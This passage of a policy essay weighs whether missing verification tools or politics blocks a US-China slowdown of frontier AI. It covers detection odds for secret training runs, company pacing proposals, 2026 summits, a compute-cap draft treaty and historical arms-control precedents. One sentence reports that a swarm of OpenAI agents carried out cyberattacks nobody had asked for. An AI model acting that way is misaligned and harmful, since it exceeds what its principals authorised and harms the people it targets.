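"In time" means before the forbidden run finishes, because after that the government has the weights and can copy them. If inspectors and spies together have a 20% chance of noticing a secret run in any given month, they would catch 93% of runs that lasted a year but only 49% of runs that lasted three months. A 49% chance is more than enough if L is 40 but too low if L is 5. If the other side needs a month to agree on a response, it has to notice a three-month run within the first two months, and the chance falls to 36%.

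Better tools raise p, but G depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by being ahead, and L depends on whether anyone would punish it for a violation. Even excellent tools achieve little if nobody is willing to act on the findings.

### Fear of the other side's cheating

A government that fully intends to keep its word may still refuse to sign, because it worries that its rival will cheat. Say an agreement is worth 10 to an honest government if its rival complies, nothing if the rival cheats and gets caught in time, and −90 if the rival gets away with it. The honest government thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will try. The agreement is then worth:

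0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − p) × 90

With a 20% chance of detection, this comes to −6.4, so the honest government stays out. It would sign only if the chance of detection were at least 56%. A 20% chance was about enough to deter a rival with a lot to lose, but the honest government needs a higher one because neither government can see the other's G and L, and because leaders sometimes cheat even when it is a bad bet.

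*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. He answered that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Verification could at least remove that reason for doubt.

Each country in the model is also a single decision-maker, although a company might cheat without its government's knowledge. The model leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Its biggest omission is the decision to sign, because it starts after both governments have done so. A government that would rather race than live under an agreement that everyone obeyed would not join even if cheating were certain to be detected.

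### What the companies asked for

The best-known version of the claim that a lack of tools is the obstacle comes from employees of frontier AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, they wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. An early version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400.

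The signatories wanted the option to buy time, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The "governance tools" they requested could include laws, treaties and bodies to run them, as well as verification. The statement lists competition as a separate obstacle, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

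Some of the companies went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
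3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of verifying it.

Amodei explained that in 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He still did not want to halt training, but he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders to confirm that they had.

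Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the idea the same day, and counts Microsoft's chief executive among the supporters. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists what a slowdown still lacked a few days later. The companies had no common standard for a suitable pace and had hardly discussed Amodei's. They would then need a way to evaluate compliance, and the government would have to remove legal barriers and bind any company that stayed out. Singer calls verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but describes the science as "nascent" and thinks it is not yet clear which tools would be most useful.

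At the end of November, Anthropic announced that, besides its voluntary 14-day wait, it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). It needed no treaty or new tool to do this. But outsiders cannot independently confirm the delay, and competitors who doubt it have no reason to match it.

Critics also distrust the AI companies that propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A similar suspicion applies to the firms that build verification equipment. Amodo argues that such equipment would let the United States and China slow down without naively trusting each other. This may well be right,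 but Amodo has an interest in the argument because it wants to build the equipment.

Within one country, missing verification tools are a poor explanation for the lack of a slowdown, because a regulator can demand chip records, send inspectors on site and protect whistleblowers. The more immediate problems are that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and that President Trump has shown no interest in requiring them to slow down. Leicht and Singer mention that some people think the president could use antitrust law to block such an agreement.

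### Who would have to stay behind?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to push China towards a deal that binds both sides.

China has some reason to suspect that American companies intend to keep it in second place. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by acting against export-control evasion and distillation. In his September essay, Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety without giving up the American lead.

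The design of an agreement affects who stays ahead. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind American developers. If both countries slow to half speed, China needs 16 months to reach the Americans' current level, so the gap in time doubles. If both instead accept a fixed ceiling on model capability, the Americans stop first and the Chinese catch up. A leader should therefore prefer a speed limit and a follower should prefer a ceiling. Countries could use tools to measure compliance with either design, but they would still have to agree on which one to adopt.

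The first Chinese reaction to Amodei's proposal was hostile. Leicht and Singer report that the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not as sharing the aim of containing China. Singer thinks this position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

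American leaders have been just as reluctant. Qi cites House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. After meeting Xi in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even a perfect verification system would not answer that objection and, if anything, would make the limit on America's lead more effective.

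Chip controls could make the bargaining harder in one respect. A threat to cut off China's supply adds to L only if China still has a supply to lose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could get a licence for, because China was trying to develop its own. The more it succeeds, the less the threat adds to L, and the harder it becomes to build a chip registry from the records of a few foreign factories. An offer to relax the controls would work better, because China would then lose its new access to chips if it broke the agreement.

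### Three summits and no limits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | What it produced on AI | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start government talks on AI | Beijing announced the talks as a formal result, while Washington issued no matching statement |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
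| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How anyone would check, and any limit on AI development |

The account of the Beijing meeting comes from the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which considered the difference between the two announcements revealing. By September, both governments were ready to announce results. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to a White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

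Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help with verification later, because two governments that test models the same way can at least agree on what a result means. The exchange wouldn't oblige either government to hold back a model that failed.

After the meeting, Bessent presented the agreement on military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, but his wording was loose. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The second wording would leave room for a good deal of autonomous fighting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement.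 It reports only that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither Reuters nor Xinhua reported this, so it is probably best to disregard the claim. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

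Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips also remained. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it could rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

No public account suggests that either government proposed a limit on AI development and then dropped it because compliance could not be verified. This is fairly strong evidence that politics was the more immediate obstacle in 2026, but it is not conclusive, because officials seldom propose an agreement that their own experts say cannot be verified.

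### A cruder agreement with existing tools

A third group thinks governments could verify a pause now if they accepted a crude one. In November 2025, MIRI published the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require countries to track their AI chips, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI models.

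Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, but they say the political will does not yet exist. So although they want better verification tools, they do not think the lack of them is what prevents an agreement.

A crude rule is easier to verify because fewer details matter. An inspector who has to decide whether a run used 4 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^25 FLOP needs good records and a way to check them. If the rule forbids all large-scale training, the inspector can look for simpler signs. For example, the two sides could disconnect the fast cables that join thousands of chips for training, and inspectors could return to check that the cables were still disconnected. Disconnecting them would also hamper large models that need many chips to answer questions.

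Compute limits are something of a compromise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that an ideal agreement might allow a dangerous project only after international experts approved the evidence for its safety. Researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so the paper uses limits on pre-training compute as a substitute.

The draft treaty's low limit is also its main technical weakness, because 290 H100s could exceed it in 100 days. Those chips would be about 0.03% of the roughly one million frontier chips that might remain untraced.

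One reply is that a run just above 10^24 FLOP would not be very dangerous. At present, a cheater would need up to a hundred times as much compute to match the leading models, and a site that could supply it is much easier to find. The low limit therefore leaves a safety margin, but better training methods will shrink it. This is presumably why the draft also restricts research, which is even harder to check.

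Existing tools also leave a gap between inspections at declared sites. An inspector can count the chips and examine the cables, but the operator could reconnect the chips after the visit, and the next inspection might be months away. Permanent inspectors would help, but both governments would have to accept foreigners living beside their most valuable data centres.

Cruder agreements also require signatories to give up more. MIRI's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would stop every leading developer from training a successor to its current model by today's methods. A limit far above today's models would be much easier to accept, but it wouldn't constrain developers until they reached it, and by then they might need fewer chips to exceed it.

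### Agreements that nobody could check

Governments have sometimes made agreements with little or no verification. Some lasted surprisingly well.

| Agreement | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No inspections, but battleships are hard to hide | The limits on battleships mostly held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Pause in nuclear testing, 1958 | None agreed | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
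| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme |
| American and Soviet promises to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | None | Both withdrew thousands, though the United States later said that Russia had not kept all its promises |
| Biden and Xi's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | None | No known breach, and outsiders would probably not notice one |

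The usual warning against an agreement without verification is the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it in 1972, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on biological weapons and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

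Western governments were suspicious but could prove little until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992. Detection that slow would come far too late for a training run that lasts three months. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy chief, later recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. If his account is accurate, fear of the other side helped to sustain the violation, and inspections in both countries might have reduced that fear.

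Diplomats spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch violators and would expose biodefence and business secrets. AI companies could raise similar objections today.

The convention still had some value. It established that no respectable government admits to having biological weapons, and the United States complied with it. But President Nixon had given up such weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because he saw little military use for them. In the model's terms, G was close to zero for the United States, while Soviet leaders thought their own G was large.

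This also helps explain why China and the United States have been able to agree on human control. The 2024 nuclear agreement, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes as a starting point for further cooperation, forbids something neither government wants to do. The Shenzhen agreement is harder to keep, because an army may fight faster if it doesn't wait for people to decide. A government would be even more tempted to secretly train a better model than anyone else's.

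A country can also use a pause to prepare for its end, as the Soviet Union evidently did during the pause in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed, it carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A country that paused AI training could likewise keep building data centres and improving its algorithms, and be ready to start a huge run on the day the pause ended.

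The naval treaty is more encouraging. Japan agreed to keep only three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain had, and complied for more than a decade, although many of its officers hated the ratio. A government may therefore accept second place for a time. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends largely on the word "permanently", so China might find it easier to sign an AI agreement that expired after two years or let the ratio change.

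### What each view would allow

People who disagree about the obstacle also tend to have different agreements in mind.

| Agreement | If tools are the obstacle | If politics is the obstacle | If existing tools are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared test methods | Possible now | Already under way | Possible, but slows nothing |
| A slowdown among American companies | Possible with outside evaluators | Needs support from Washington | Possible now |
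| A US-China halt to all large training runs | Too risky until hidden chips are easier to find | Needs terms under which neither side stays behind for good | Possible with inspectors and a chip register |
| US-China limits that let some training continue | Needs years of development | Needs agreement on a speed limit or a ceiling | Not yet |
| A ban on research towards superintelligence | No reliable method | Needs a much greater fear of AI on both sides | Partly, through laws, interviews and whistleblowers |

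The lack of verification tools matters most for the limits in the fourth row. Governments would probably find these limits the most attractive, because they could slow the riskiest work and keep most of AI's economic benefits, but they would need to know what each large run was doing. Better tools would therefore help governments enforce an agreement and also allow agreements under which they give up less of those benefits.

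In their US-China paper, which appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the available tools, inspectors and audits fit most naturally under oversight, repeated calculations and zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps or secure chips under infrastructure.

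Those approaches would suit different stages of cooperation. Oversight could begin soonest, since it relies mainly on people and access. Proofs would reveal less to the other side but cannot yet cover a frontier training run. Infrastructure could monitor a whole site continuously, once both governments trusted the equipment. Shih and colleagues present their work as preparation for the more ambitious measures that more capable AI may require. They speak for neither government, but their paper shows that researchers from both countries can work on verification together while their leaders reject limits.

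The official dialogue could include some of the same work. IFP recommends that the United States use it to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. This would not require China to accept second place or Trump to accept a limit, so it is one of the few steps compatible with all three views.

### Does waiting make restraint harder?

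Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that it does. Companies keep buying chips, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that better methods cut this by a factor of three every year. The number of H100s that could train it in 100 days would then fall like this:

| Agreement starts | H100s needed | How easy the site is to find |
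|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | Satellites should see it, unless someone has hidden it well |
| In one year | 9,600 | Close to the size at which satellites become unreliable |
| In two years | 3,200 | Draws about as much power as a site that the published classifier missed |
| In five years | 120 | About the size of a shipping container |

The factor of three is an assumption, but a slower rate would only delay the same result. Harack and colleagues think that serious effort could produce good checks on declared data centres in about five years. On these figures, a cheat would hardly need a data centre by then. A government that waited for those checks before signing an agreement might be able to inspect large sites reliably but have little chance of finding small ones.

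Waiting also has some advantages, since tools would improve and governments might learn more about which models are dangerous. A serious accident could change the politics within weeks. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sets its scenario for a verified slowdown after such an accident. The US and China might then be ready to sign an agreement at once, but they would have only the tools already built and the chip records already kept.
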